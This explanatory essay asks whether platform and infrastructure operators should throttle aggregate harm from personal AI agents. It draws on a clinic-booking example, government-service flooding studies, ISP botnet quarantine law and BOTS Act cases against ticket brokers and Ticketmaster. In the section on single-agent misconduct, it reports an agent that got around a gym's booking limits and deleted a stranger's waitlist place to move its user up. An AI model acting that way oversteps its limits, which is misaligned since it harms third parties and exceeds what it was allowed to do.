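# Duties of Platform and Infrastructure Operators to Throttle Harmful Aggregate Behavior by AI Agents

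## How harmless requests add up to harm

A personal agent is an AI system that acts online for one user. It searches, books, applies or pays in that person's name, usually on a short instruction and without asking again at each step. It combines a large language model, which is a program that generates text, with tools, which are functions that let the model read a web page, fill in a form or send money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 such tools and sorted them by whether they let an agent read, reason or act. Tools that act, by changing something outside the agent, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, measured by downloads. About 90% of the downloads were for software work, so the trend mostly reflects programming rather than personal errands such as booking appointments.

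An agent developer is the company that builds and supplies a personal agent. An operator is whoever runs a system that many agents must pass through, such as a clinic with a booking site, a ticket seller, a stock exchange or a payment network. Operators matter because they often control a chokepoint, a place in a network that traffic cannot easily avoid. There they can throttle activity, which means slow, cap, delay or temporarily halt it. Whether they should have a duty to throttle is a question about aggregate harm, the harm that many actions produce together when no single action would have caused it or broken a rule.

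### A clinic with 20,000 patients

Suppose a clinic's booking site can serve 200 requests a second, and each of the clinic's 20,000 patients has an agent that checks for a cancelled slot every 30 seconds. Together the agents send about 667 requests a second (20,000 ÷ 30), more than three times what the site can serve, and the site fails. Each agent uses only about 0.017% of the capacity, so switching off any one of them would not prevent the failure. The site could have handled the first 6,000 agents (6,000 ÷ 30 = 200), but it would be odd to blame the 6,001st, which did the same thing as the others.

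The extra traffic does not help the patients. If every agent checked every two minutes, the load would be about 167 requests a second, which the site could handle. A cancelled slot goes to the first agent to check after it opens, so a patient's chance of getting it is roughly their agent's checking rate divided by the sum of all agents' rates. With equal rates, that chance is 1 in 20,000 whether the agents check every two minutes or every 30 seconds. Slots would not stay open noticeably longer either, because at 167 checks a second some agent would find a new slot within about six thousandths of a second on average.

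But the two-minute interval is not stable. Suppose 19,999 agents keep to it and one goes back to checking every 30 seconds. Its user's chance rises from 1 in 20,000 to almost 4 in 20,000, and the load on the site rises by 0.025 requests a second, which nobody will notice. Every other user has the same incentive. If they all act on it, each is back at 1 in 20,000 and the site is down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each user gains by checking more often, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had done it.

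So who is to blame? Hardly the user, who wanted an earlier appointment and has probably never seen the checking interval. The agent did what its user asked, through a public page, at a pace that a determined person with a browser could match. The agent developer comes closest, since it may well have picked the 30 seconds. But it does not know that the clinic's limit is 200, it cannot count the requests from other developers' agents, and if it alone slows down, its customers lose their slots to everyone else's. Where the agent is a free program on the user's own computer, the developer may see no traffic at all. (If one developer supplied all 20,000 agents and ran them on its own servers, it could do the counting itself, and the case against it would be a good deal stronger.)

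Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the same gap in knowledge throughout the supply chain. They distinguish the developer who trains a model, the deployers who adapt it, the user who sets it to work, and the recipient, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know how they will use a model but not its weaknesses. Reed and colleagues have in mind users that are regulated firms, such as banks, which at least have compliance staff, unlike a patient.

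A lawsuit might not help the clinic. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable however careful they were), at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. The clinic would then have to prove negligence, and one page view every 30 seconds is weak evidence of that.

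In the example, only the clinic sees the total, because its server logs hold every request. It also knows its own capacity and can change the rules of its own site. A hosting company in front of the site might see the total too, but then it is also an operator. None of this puts the clinic at fault. Whether the power to prevent a harm should bring a duty to prevent it is a separate question, with its own legal and economic arguments.

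### Three kinds of aggregate harm

The clinic's site fails from overload, meaning it receives more requests than it can handle. A second kind of harm occurs when many agents make the same move at once, and a third when they crowd people out of scarce goods. These harms need different remedies, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

The nearest real cases of overload come from government offices. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that AI agents cause and that substantially strains a service. They searched 12 countries, began with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases in which a reputable source attributed the change to AI. That source was a government official in 58 cases. Some German social courts, for instance, attributed a 55% rise in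 their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-written claims. Most of the people behind these surges seem to have acted in good faith, filing requests they were entitled to file.

This evidence supports the clinic story less than it seems to. Schmitz and colleagues say their method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT came out. They also count ordinary chatbots as agents. In almost all their cases, a person had a chatbot write the text and then filed it by hand; agents that navigate government websites on their own are "not yet evident". The strain so far is moderate. Submissions became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in only 60% (half involved both), which matters for anyone who hopes to solve overload by counting requests. A cap on the number of filings does little about the 4,000-page letters that German courts have received.

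*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested overload in a cruder laboratory setting. Seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to try for a shared resource with room for between one and six of them. The models did not know the capacity or how many of them there were. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, a baseline in which each agent flipped a weighted coin produced the least overload, and agents that learned from experience did worse. When there was more room, the ranking reversed. The ratio of capacity to population therefore determined which design caused the least overload, and in a case like the clinic's, the operator is best placed to know that ratio.

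Johnson also stresses that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most successful type won 84% of the time, although demand exceeded capacity in about 92% of rounds. This is less striking because agents also won by staying out of an overloaded round, so most of those wins must have come from holding back rather than using the resource. The models were also tiny, although Johnson reports that much larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

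Now suppose each of the clinic's agents checks only every two minutes. At noon the clinic announces that ten slots have opened, and 20,000 agents respond within the same second. That is 100 seconds of work arriving in one second, even though the day's average load is safe. The damage comes from many agents doing the same thing at the same time. Stein mentions the financial version, an "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw their users' money at once and the bank runs short of cash.

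*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which harmless individual choices added up to harm. Fifty copies of one GPT model chose each day between two identical roads. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average was 64 minutes. The researchers then added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd that road. About 96% of the agents then stayed on the more crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

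The agents there were copies of one model reading the same message, and they drew the same conclusion from it without colluding or breaking a rule. It is uncertain how far this carries over to mixed traffic. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction without all choosing one road, and groups of human players stayed near an even split. In groups of 20 agents that otherwise received plain travel times, warning 5 of them cut the average from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. An operator that sends everyone the same notice can therefore help cause the rush it then has to throttle.

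Reed and colleagues expect similar convergence in finance, where many firms may run agents that share training data and underlying models. Their claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional seems wrong, since depositors can cause a bank run without coordinating, but the concern about agents acting quickly and alike does not depend on it.

Crowding out can happen even on a site that never slows down. If the clinic buys enough servers to handle all 667 requests a second, agents will still take every cancelled slot within a fraction of a second. Patients without an agent, who telephone or check the site over lunch, will never find one open. Each booking is valid and the servers keep up with the load, but access to care now depends on having an agent.

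There is little evidence that personal agents already crowd people out. Stein lists this among the structural risks of agents and says that such risks are mostly theoretical so far. In the road experiment, people even did better than the agents. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people gradually moved to the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. But the people gained because the agents were predictable and the road was open to everyone. Agents' speed gives them an advantage in claiming a cancelled appointment, which goes to whoever is first.

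### Misconduct by a single agent

Aggregate harm is easy to confuse with the more familiar problem of a single agent doing something wrong. The best-known example of that problem in 2026 involves an Australian gym. On 10 August, ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his assistant to book his fitness classes. The assistant was OpenClaw, a free agent program, reportedly running on Anthropic's Claude. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, it got around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the software did not check whether users were cancelling their own places, removed the person at the top of the list, and told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. It could not restore that person's place when he asked.

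The account comes from Andrew and his exchanges with the agent. Many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), repeated the main facts and credited them to ABC. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* found no report of charges and noted that the computer offences that might apply require a person to have known the access or change was unauthorised.

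If the story is true, a single agent was enough to harm the stranger. The remedy is to check that the person cancelling a place is the person who holds it. A cap on traffic would not have helped, because the harm did not depend on the number of requests. At the clinic, the harm comes from the combined volume of many agents' requests, so a cap would help and an identity check would not. The site can go down even if it has no security flaws, because it was built to accept every one of those requests. ASD advises individuals that a human should review and approve what an agent does. Following that advice might well have saved the stranger's place in the queue, but it would not protect the clinic, because each of 20,000 patients would see nothing wrong with a request to check for cancellations and would approve it.

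### Five questions for every case

Operators of many kinds have faced aggregate harm, most of them long before personal agents existed. Five questions make their experience comparable.

1. Who can see the total? At the clinic it is the operator. Elsewhere several operators may each see a part of it.
2. What can the operator do? The simplest throttle is a rate limit, a cap on requests in a given time, but an operator can also check identities, charge a fee, pause everything, or change the rule that makes speed pay.
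3. What does the law require? It may demand action, merely allow it, or forbid it. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications, which rules out one of the quickest ways to reduce a surge.
4. Did the measure work? Governments responded in 56% of the flooding cases, and Schmitz and colleagues judge that the responses appear effective, but they also expect some barriers to weaken as agents improve. CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to tell people from programs, no longer do so reliably.
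5. Who was wrongly shut out? Japanese authorities answered one surge of public comments by blocking internet addresses, and an address can belong to a whole office. Fees and in-person appointments fall hardest on people who are poor or unused to computers. An operator may also overblock, refusing legitimate activity to avoid blame for the harmful kind, and if it sells an agent of its own, it has a commercial reason to begin with its rivals'.

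## Internet providers and infected computers: the argument for operator responsibility

In the early 2000s, legal scholars debated a duty of this kind for internet providers. Attackers had learned to take over home computers with malicious software and command them as a group, known as a botnet. A botnet can flood a website with requests until the site fails, as the clinic's patients did by accident. One machine adds almost nothing to such an attack, and its owner is usually innocent. Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues point out that attackers often compromise consumer devices without the owner's knowledge.

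The attacker is guilty but hard to find, so the remaining candidate for responsibility is the internet service provider (ISP), the operator in this case. The ISP carries everything an infected machine sends and can cut the machine's connection.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured which types of network contain machines infected with Mirai, a family of malicious software that infects cameras, routers and other household devices. Mirai scans the internet for new victims, and its probes carry a recognisable mark. The researchers detected these probes by monitoring about 300,000 unused internet addresses, which receive little legitimate traffic. Between January 2016 and April 2018, the probes came from 96 million addresses. Of the roughly 90 million that the researchers sorted by type of network, 87.6% belonged to consumer broadband providers.

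Providers as a group are therefore well placed to act. But the infections were spread across 21,196 networks in 232 countries, and each provider could stop only those among its own customers.

### The argument for liability

Economists of law often start from the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay when the harm occurs gives it a reason to prevent the harm, whether or not it is morally at fault.

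This leads to gatekeeper liability when applied to someone other than the wrongdoer. Gatekeeper liability holds a party legally responsible for someone else's harmful conduct that it could have prevented. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose it on people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, drew on his work and other law-and-economics scholarship to argue that ISPs are good candidates.

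They begin with a case in which such liability is unnecessary. If a delivery driver can pay for any accident he causes, and he and his employer can bargain freely, the two will agree on whatever precautions are worth the money, whichever of them the law holds responsible. The law matters when nobody can find the wrongdoer, when the wrongdoer cannot pay, or when the parties cannot bargain. All three conditions apply to botnets. Attackers make themselves hard to trace and could never pay for damage that some estimates put in the billions of dollars. Providers could in theory contract to compensate one another for the harm their customers cause, but there are so many providers, and the threats change so fast, that the contracts would always be out of date.

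Lichtman and Posner then look for a party with control, meaning one that can detect or prevent the harm. An internet provider can notice when a home connection starts sending a continuous stream of messages, much as a bank notices odd purchases on a stolen card. It can phone the customer, slow the connection or shut it off. They also consider how liability affects the activity level, since a company that has to pay even for harm it cannot prevent will raise its price and do less of the business that causes the harm. They give this effect less weight for internet providers because new customers also benefit other people in ways the provider cannot charge for.

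Meeting these conditions makes a company only a candidate for liability. Lichtman and Posner give the counterexample of the telephone company, which could deter prank calls by monitoring everyone's calling patterns. They would probably not make it liable, because the monitoring would invade privacy and the company would interfere with many legitimate calls.

The argument has a weakness when applied to aggregate harm. Lichtman and Posner concede that the careless owner of an infected computer is easy to find and can afford to pay for the small share of the damage it did. The only obstacle is that suing thousands of such owners costs more than it recovers. This practical reason for turning to the provider would weaken if someone found a cheap way to collect many small sums.

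Lichtman and Posner point out that Microsoft could also help by blocking internet access for any computer whose software is more than, say, ten days out of date. Instead, it lets customers decide whether to install updates. Each customer may decide that an update isn't worth the trouble, even though all of them would be safer if everyone installed it.

### Harper's objection

Jim Harper (2005) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in *How to regulate the Net?* that it is unjust to hold people responsible for an act unless they planned it, carried it out or took part in it.

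The law does not follow Harper's principle consistently. Landlords, for example, can be liable for taking too few precautions against crimes that harm their tenants. This does not prove Harper wrong, since the law may be unjust there too, but his principle also excuses fewer providers than it seems to. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, notes that many of the exploited devices are the providers' own routers, and a company that hands out an insecure router has played some part in what the router does. A provider that has received a report naming an infected connection also knows what it is carrying. Harper's objection is strong against a duty to search for infections but much weaker against a duty to act on a report.

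The digital-rights group EFF sided with Harper because it expected that liability would make providers lock down the internet to protect themselves, often in ways that would reduce their customers' privacy and freedom.

### Why a liable provider blocks too much

Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, had already explained why this might happen. A provider liable for everything its users do pays for the harm it lets through, but the users bear most of the loss when it blocks something legitimate. Hamdani's example is Yale University. The rock group Metallica sued Yale in April 2000 because students were using its network to swap music through Napster, and Yale promptly blocked the service. Any lawful use of Napster was worth something to the students but very little to Yale.

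Suppose a provider receives a warning that a household's connection is infected. In this invented example, an infected connection left online will do €40 of damage to strangers over the next two weeks. A quarantine would prevent that damage, but it would cost the provider €5 in staff time and the household €15 in lost internet use. The quarantine is worth its total cost of €20 only if the warning is at least 50% likely to be correct (0.5 × €40 = €20).

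A provider with no liability saves nothing by spending €5 on a quarantine, so it leaves the connection alone even when it is certain of the infection. A provider that must pay for all the damage quarantines too readily, because it does not bear the household's €15 cost. It will act whenever the warning is more than 12.5% likely to be correct (0.125 × €40 = €5). With a 30% warning, it spends €5 to avoid an expected payment of €12. Counting everyone's costs, that is €20 spent to prevent an expected €12 of damage, and in seven cases out of ten the household had no infection.

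Competition can narrow the gap, because a provider that loses customers after a wrongful quarantine starts to bear some of their €15 loss. Hamdani thinks this works only in some markets. An auction site that takes a percentage of each sale loses money when it removes a lawful listing, so its interests are close to its sellers'. But a university that gives its students free internet access loses hardly anything when it blocks a site they like.

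Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses benefit people who do not pay them. A restaurant brings customers to the shops next door, but nobody suggests exempting it from the health code for that reason. If liability makes internet access too expensive for some people, they say, the government should subsidise access and leave the liability in place. They add that liable providers would mostly exclude risky customers, whereas an attack can slow everyone's connection.

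A subsidy for each subscriber is a good answer to the worry about prices. It is less convincing about mistaken quarantines, because a household remains a subscriber while its connection is off, so the subsidy gives the provider no reason to check warnings more carefully.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under strict liability, the provider pays no matter how careful it was, which produces the 12.5% threshold in the example. Rules that make banks reimburse defrauded customers can have a similar effect. The advantage of strict liability is that courts don't have to work out what the provider should have done. Lichtman and Posner suspect that this is why employers are strictly liable for accidents their employees cause at work.

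Hamdani suggests keeping strict liability in some markets but reducing the penalty. In the example, a penalty of €10 instead of €40 would move the provider's threshold to the right level (0.5 × €10 = €5). He warns that this works only for companies that lose something each time they block. If software quarantined computers at no cost to the provider, any penalty above zero would lead the provider to block on the slightest suspicion. The warning is quite relevant to personal agents, because slowing a program may cost an operator almost nothing.

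Under a negligence rule, the provider pays only if it failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. A court would count the household's €15 as well as the provider's €5, for a total of €20. It would therefore not find the provider negligent for ignoring a 30% warning, where the expected damage is €12, but would if the provider ignored an 80% warning, where the expected damage is €32. If courts judged accurately, providers would quarantine the right connections.

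But courts see these cases after something has gone wrong. They see the damage, not the households that lost their connections needlessly. A provider that is unsure what a court will require can protect itself for €5 a household, so it has a reason to quarantine more than negligence law requires. Hamdani's alternative is for lawmakers to specify the level of monitoring in advance.

A safe harbour does something similar by protecting operators that follow set steps. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a version for AI agents, in which companies would receive immunity in return for measures such as outside audits. For ISPs, the law could protect any provider that quarantines the connections on an approved list within a day and releases customers once they report a repair. The provider would know exactly what to do but would have no legal reason to do better.

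Whether a safe harbour encourages overblocking depends on its terms. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects providers that quickly disable access to infringing material. It also protects them against claims over material they disabled in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, so removal is always the safe choice. To give operators a reason to check first, a safe harbour would have to withhold protection from careless blocking as well as careless inaction.

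A badly designed rule can also punish an operator for trying to prevent harm. In the 1990s, one American court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor of its users' messages, like a bookshop, and held it not liable for defamation. Another treated Prodigy as a publisher because it deleted some messages, which exposed it to liability for those it missed. Providers learned that it was safer not to monitor messages. Congress responded in 1996 with a broad immunity, and by 2004, as Lichtman and Posner complained, a court had extended it to malicious code. American law at that point largely left providers free to stop infected machines without requiring them to.

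### What happened when a provider acted

Çetin and colleagues tested quarantine with a European ISP that has several million customers and had chosen to act against Mirai. The ISP relied on Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation, for a daily list of infected addresses on its network.

The ISP then quarantined the customer's connection. The household could reach only 41 domains, which covered clean-up tools, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Any other page led to a notice with instructions. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, although they lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask staff for help. Those who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

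From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine, to an email only, or to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted an infection as never removed if it reappeared in the 21 days after the test period. The table also includes three groups that were not randomly assigned.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
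|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with a clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (control) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with the ISP's older notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| ISP's cheaper brand, no notice (not randomised) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| ISP's business customers, no notice (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked, but email made no measurable difference. The gap between quarantine and the control group is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.036), though the groups were small. Surprisingly, 74% of the control group was also clean after two weeks. Quarantine added 18 percentage points, so the ISP cut off between five and six households for each additional one that was clean by then. The difference was larger after five days, when 88% of the quarantined customers were clean, against 60% of the control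 group. Speed matters because an infected device can attack others for as long as it stays infected.

Restarting a device removes Mirai, which probably explains much of the spontaneous recovery. About 37% of the infections in the control group appeared only once or twice and vanished within an hour. A provider that works from a daily list will therefore sometimes cut off a household whose device is already clean.

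The lasting recovery is harder to explain. In the laboratory, Mirai reinfected vulnerable devices within minutes, but only 5 of the 97 customers in the older quarantine group had another infection in the following five months. Many customers had run anti-virus software on their PCs, which does not clean an infected camera. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory. Without a better one, it is risky to assume that quarantine would work as well against other malicious software, especially software that survives a restart.

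The ISP never quarantined its business customers or those of its cheaper brand. A plausible reason is that losing a business customer or helping a low-price one is expensive, and the ISP considered only its own costs. Çetin and colleagues expect quarantine to be hard to extend because ISPs have weak incentives to use it, and Noroozian describes it as effective but costly. The best evidence for some legal duty is that quarantine worked and the ISP still applied it to only part of its network.

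The experiment also shows why the duty should depend on what the provider knows. Shadowserver's list covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see on the ISP's consumer network. Strict liability would make the ISP pay for the other nine-tenths as well. The ISP might respond by buying better detection, or by cutting off anyone who looked suspicious.

### From infected devices to personal agents

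Cleaning an infected camera stops it from working for an attacker and takes nothing away from its owner. A personal agent does what its user wants, so there is nothing to clean, and slowing it removes part of what the user got it for. The household's €15 loss ends when the quarantine does, but the loss to an agent's user continues for as long as the limit lasts.

How much a limit hurts users depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. At the clinic, limiting every agent to one check every two minutes would barely affect patients, because their chances of getting a slot would not change. Limiting only one developer's agents would put their users at a serious disadvantage, and might suit an operator that sells its own agent. In a bank run, even an equal limit hurts customers, because they want the money itself and some of them need it today.

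Detection also differs, because Mirai's probes carry a mark and a patient's request for an open appointment does not. A warning that a camera is infected is either right or wrong, but a request is harmless until too many others arrive with it, so every agent the clinic slows is innocent. In this respect, agents are more like the telephone calls for which Lichtman and Posner rejected liability than the worms for which they wanted it. The resemblance is only partial, because the clinic can cap the number of requests without examining what anyone is doing, which raises fewer privacy concerns than monitoring people's calls.

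Botnets mostly attack people on other networks, so an ISP has little reason of its own to intervene. A clinic, by contrast, already has a reason to keep its own booking site running. A legal duty adds more when the harm falls on someone other than the operator. For example, if AI agents take every cancelled appointment, the clinic is still full, but patients without agents lose out.

### User, agent developer or operator

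Users are poorly placed to bear the duty, even though the agents act for them. If an outage costs the clinic €20,000, an equal share for each of its 20,000 patients is €1, which is less than the cost of a letter demanding it. The threat of a €1 bill would not change anyone's behaviour, and patients cannot tell whether the site is near its limit. It would be fair to hold users responsible for deliberately removing a limit that came with the agent, but few will do that.

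The agent developer is in much the same position as Microsoft in Lichtman and Posner's example. A single update could change the checking interval for all its customers, probably at a lower cost than anything the clinic could do. The law is also moving towards holding developers responsible. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites a California statute, AB 316, which prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously.

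That is of limited help to the clinic. Yao would have courts read the log of an agent's actions to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. This works well for one of his cases, in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at Davos and it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. The log of a patient's agent would show no such departure. It would show only that the agent checked for appointments as instructed, and would not cover the other 19,999 agents.

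The operator can see the total traffic, but it is not always the cheapest cost avoider. An ISP with millions of customers can pay for staff to handle quarantines. A clinic may have one person who looks after both the website and the printers, and a duty to run sophisticated traffic controls could cost it more than the outages do. Haykel's report also describes no-fault compensation, which pays victims without deciding who was to blame. For the clinic, that might be cheaper than a lawsuit, but it would not prevent the outage.

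Lichtman and Posner favoured dividing liability according to each party's carelessness, so that customers would still have a reason to protect their own computers. Under a similar division for agents, the clinic would be responsible for publishing a limit it can support and applying it equally, and developers for building agents that obey it. The developer would not need to know the total, and an agent that slowed down would not lose its place to competitors as long as they slowed down too. The clinic would still have to enforce the limit against agents that ignored it, including free programs that users run and alter on their own computers.

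## Ticket sellers: the BOTS Act and the case against Ticketmaster

Concert organisers already publish limits of this kind. An artist may limit each buyer to four tickets so that more fans can get in at the original price. Professional resellers, known as brokers or scalpers, want hundreds, so they get around the limit by using many accounts or addresses. This is called identity splitting, or a Sybil attack in computer science.

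The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) makes it illegal to get around a ticket seller's limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, at first used it only against brokers. In September 2025, the FTC also sued Ticketmaster, the largest American ticketing company, and its parent, Live Nation. The FTC claims that Ticketmaster let brokers ignore the limits and then broke the Act by reselling the tickets those brokers had bought. If the FTC wins, an operator that profits from breaches of its own limits could be liable for them.

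### What the Act prohibits

Subparagraph (A) prohibits anyone from circumventing the technological controls that a ticket issuer uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its posted rules about the order in which people buy, such as a queue. A ticket issuer is anyone who makes event tickets available to the public, including a venue, promoter, sports team or company that sells on their behalf, such as Ticketmaster.

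Subparagraph (B) concerns what happens to the tickets afterwards. It prohibits selling, or offering to sell, a ticket that somebody obtained by violating (A) if the seller:

- took part directly in the circumvention,
- had the ability to control it, or
- knew or should have known about it.

Any one of these is enough. Read literally, "ability to control" makes a seller liable for circumvention it could have stopped, even if the seller didn't know about it. This is close to gatekeeper liability, but it applies only to someone who sells the tickets.

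The FTC can seek fines from anyone who knew or should have realised that the conduct was illegal. The National Law Review puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation. State attorneys general can sue for an injunction or for compensation for their residents. The Act exempts people who use software to investigate violations or to research security flaws. It covers only public events at venues with room for more than 200 people, so it does not protect clinic appointments or restaurant reservations.

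The Act does not require a ticket issuer to set a purchase limit or to enforce one it has posted. If an issuer has no limit and no rules about the order of purchases, buyers have nothing to circumvent. Congress let issuers choose how to throttle purchases and made it illegal for others to evade those controls.

The House of Representatives had passed a different version, the similarly named *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016*. It targeted the sale and use of circumvention software, so it could have reached the companies that supply such software, including agent developers. The final Act targets the person who does the circumventing, with or without software, which makes it harder to reach a developer that only supplies the program.

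### Cases against brokers

The FTC first used the Act in January 2021, more than four years after it passed. It announced settlements with three New York brokers, Cartisim, Just In Time Tickets and Concert Specials, which it accused of using software and false accounts to buy tickets in bulk. The penalties came to about $31 million, but the brokers could not afford that and agreed to pay $3.7 million.

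In August 2025 the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group. Chief Judge George Russell set out the allegations in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. The FTC alleges the company and its associates obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. Some were in invented names, some belonged to friends and family, and the brokers bought hundreds from strangers. They allegedly used proxy services, which hide a computer's internet address, and SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards so one buyer can receive verification codes for many phone numbers. Between November 2022 and December 2023, according to the FTC, they bought more than 107,265 tickets.

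For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, the FTC says they bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, so each account may have stayed within the limit, and only someone who knew the same people controlled all 49 could have seen the breach. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a four-ticket limit, they allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts, an average of 5.5. At least some of those accounts must have exceeded the limit, which Ticketmaster could have noticed without linking them.

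Key Investment asked the court to dismiss the case because it did not use bots. Judge Russell refused on 28 April 2026, pointing out that the Act applies to "any person" and that its operative text never mentions bots. Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the Act, and Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, had filed a brief saying that they never meant to confine it to bots. The judge added that people working together could cause the same harm as software.

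Key Investment also argued that it had not circumvented anything, because Ticketmaster condoned its conduct. Judge Russell replied that the Act's applicability "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies". He left for later the question of whether Ticketmaster had encouraged the purchases. A motion to dismiss tests only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish that the company did what was alleged.

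The FTC has continued its enforcement since then. In July 2026 a Georgia broker, apparently Elite Events, agreed to pay $300,000. According to Law360's *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims*, the government had accused it of using many intermediaries and proxies to hoard tickets for artists such as Metallica. On 15 October the FTC and the Justice Department accused a California technology company of illegally buying millions of tickets. These included about 7,000 for Beyoncé's 2023 tour, according to Berg (2026) in *Feds Say Co. Skirted Rules To Buy, Resell 7K Beyonce Tickets*. Goodrich and Khodor (2026), in *FTC's BOTS Act Blitz Raises Stakes For Ticket Resellers*, say the FTC now uses the Act against many of the tactics and tools of ticket resellers.

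It is doubtful that this deters brokers much. Taylor Kurth, one of the defendants in the Key Investment case, accepted a consent decree in Washington State in 2018 over software that evaded Ticketmaster's controls, and the FTC alleges that he continued anyway. If a court counted each of Key Investment's 107,265 tickets as a violation, the maximum fine would be about $5.7 billion, roughly a thousand times what the FTC says the brokers netted from them. But there are many brokers, and a large fine matters little to one who expects to escape it.

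All of these purchases passed through a single company, Ticketmaster. Lichtman and Posner's reasons for holding internet providers accountable for hackers' attacks apply to Ticketmaster too, though unlike an internet provider during an attack, it earned a commission on the purchases.

### What the FTC says Ticketmaster did

The FTC and seven states filed their complaint against Live Nation and Ticketmaster in California on 18 September 2025. It concerns ticket limits and fees that appeared only at checkout. No court has yet tested the allegations about ticket limits against evidence.

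The FTC says in its *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Ticketmaster can see how many tickets a broker buys across accounts. According to the FTC, the menu on Ticketmaster's purchase page doesn't go above the ticket limit, the company blocks repeated attempts from the same internet address, and a system called TicketCounter looks for accounts that act together, including after the sale. The FTC says Ticketmaster has been able to identify particular brokers, their accounts and their excess tickets since at least 2018, and that it could cancel those tickets but generally does not.

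According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. That is about 49,000 tickets per broker but only 39 per account. An account with 39 tickets for various events might belong to a keen concertgoer, so the pattern becomes obvious only when someone combines the accounts. Ticketmaster supplies brokers with TradeDesk, a program for managing large stocks of tickets. The FTC says TradeDesk automatically combines a broker's purchases from different accounts.

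The FTC's most damaging allegation is that Ticketmaster chose not to act against brokers. The agency quotes a senior executive admitting that the company turns a "blind eye" to them "as a matter of policy". It also says that whenever Ticketmaster found a measure that worked, the company either declined to adopt it or later dropped it, which let scalpers "go wild again".

Ticketmaster's alleged motive is that it can charge fees on the same seat twice. As a hypothetical example, suppose it earns 20% of the price on every sale. It earns $20 when a fan buys a $100 ticket and uses it. If a broker buys that ticket instead and resells it through Ticketmaster for $250, the company earns another $50. The FTC cites an internal estimate that stopping the brokers would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

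Hamdani's example of an auction site therefore seems less reassuring, because the site's commission discourages it from removing unlawful listings as well as lawful ones.

Live Nation disputes this account in its *Notice of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). It says Ticketmaster leads the industry in fighting scalpers and has invested in waiting rooms, queues, automatic blocking and verification codes. It also says that event organisers set the ticket limits, and that Ticketmaster reserves the right to cancel orders that exceed them but has never promised to catch every one.

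### Live Nation's defence and the FTC's reply

Live Nation first denies that it "sells" resale tickets. It argues that (A) covers a scalper's purchases and (B) covers the same scalper's sales, and that the ticket holder is the seller while Ticketmaster only provides the marketplace. Courts applying other laws have said much the same about StubHub, eBay and Amazon.

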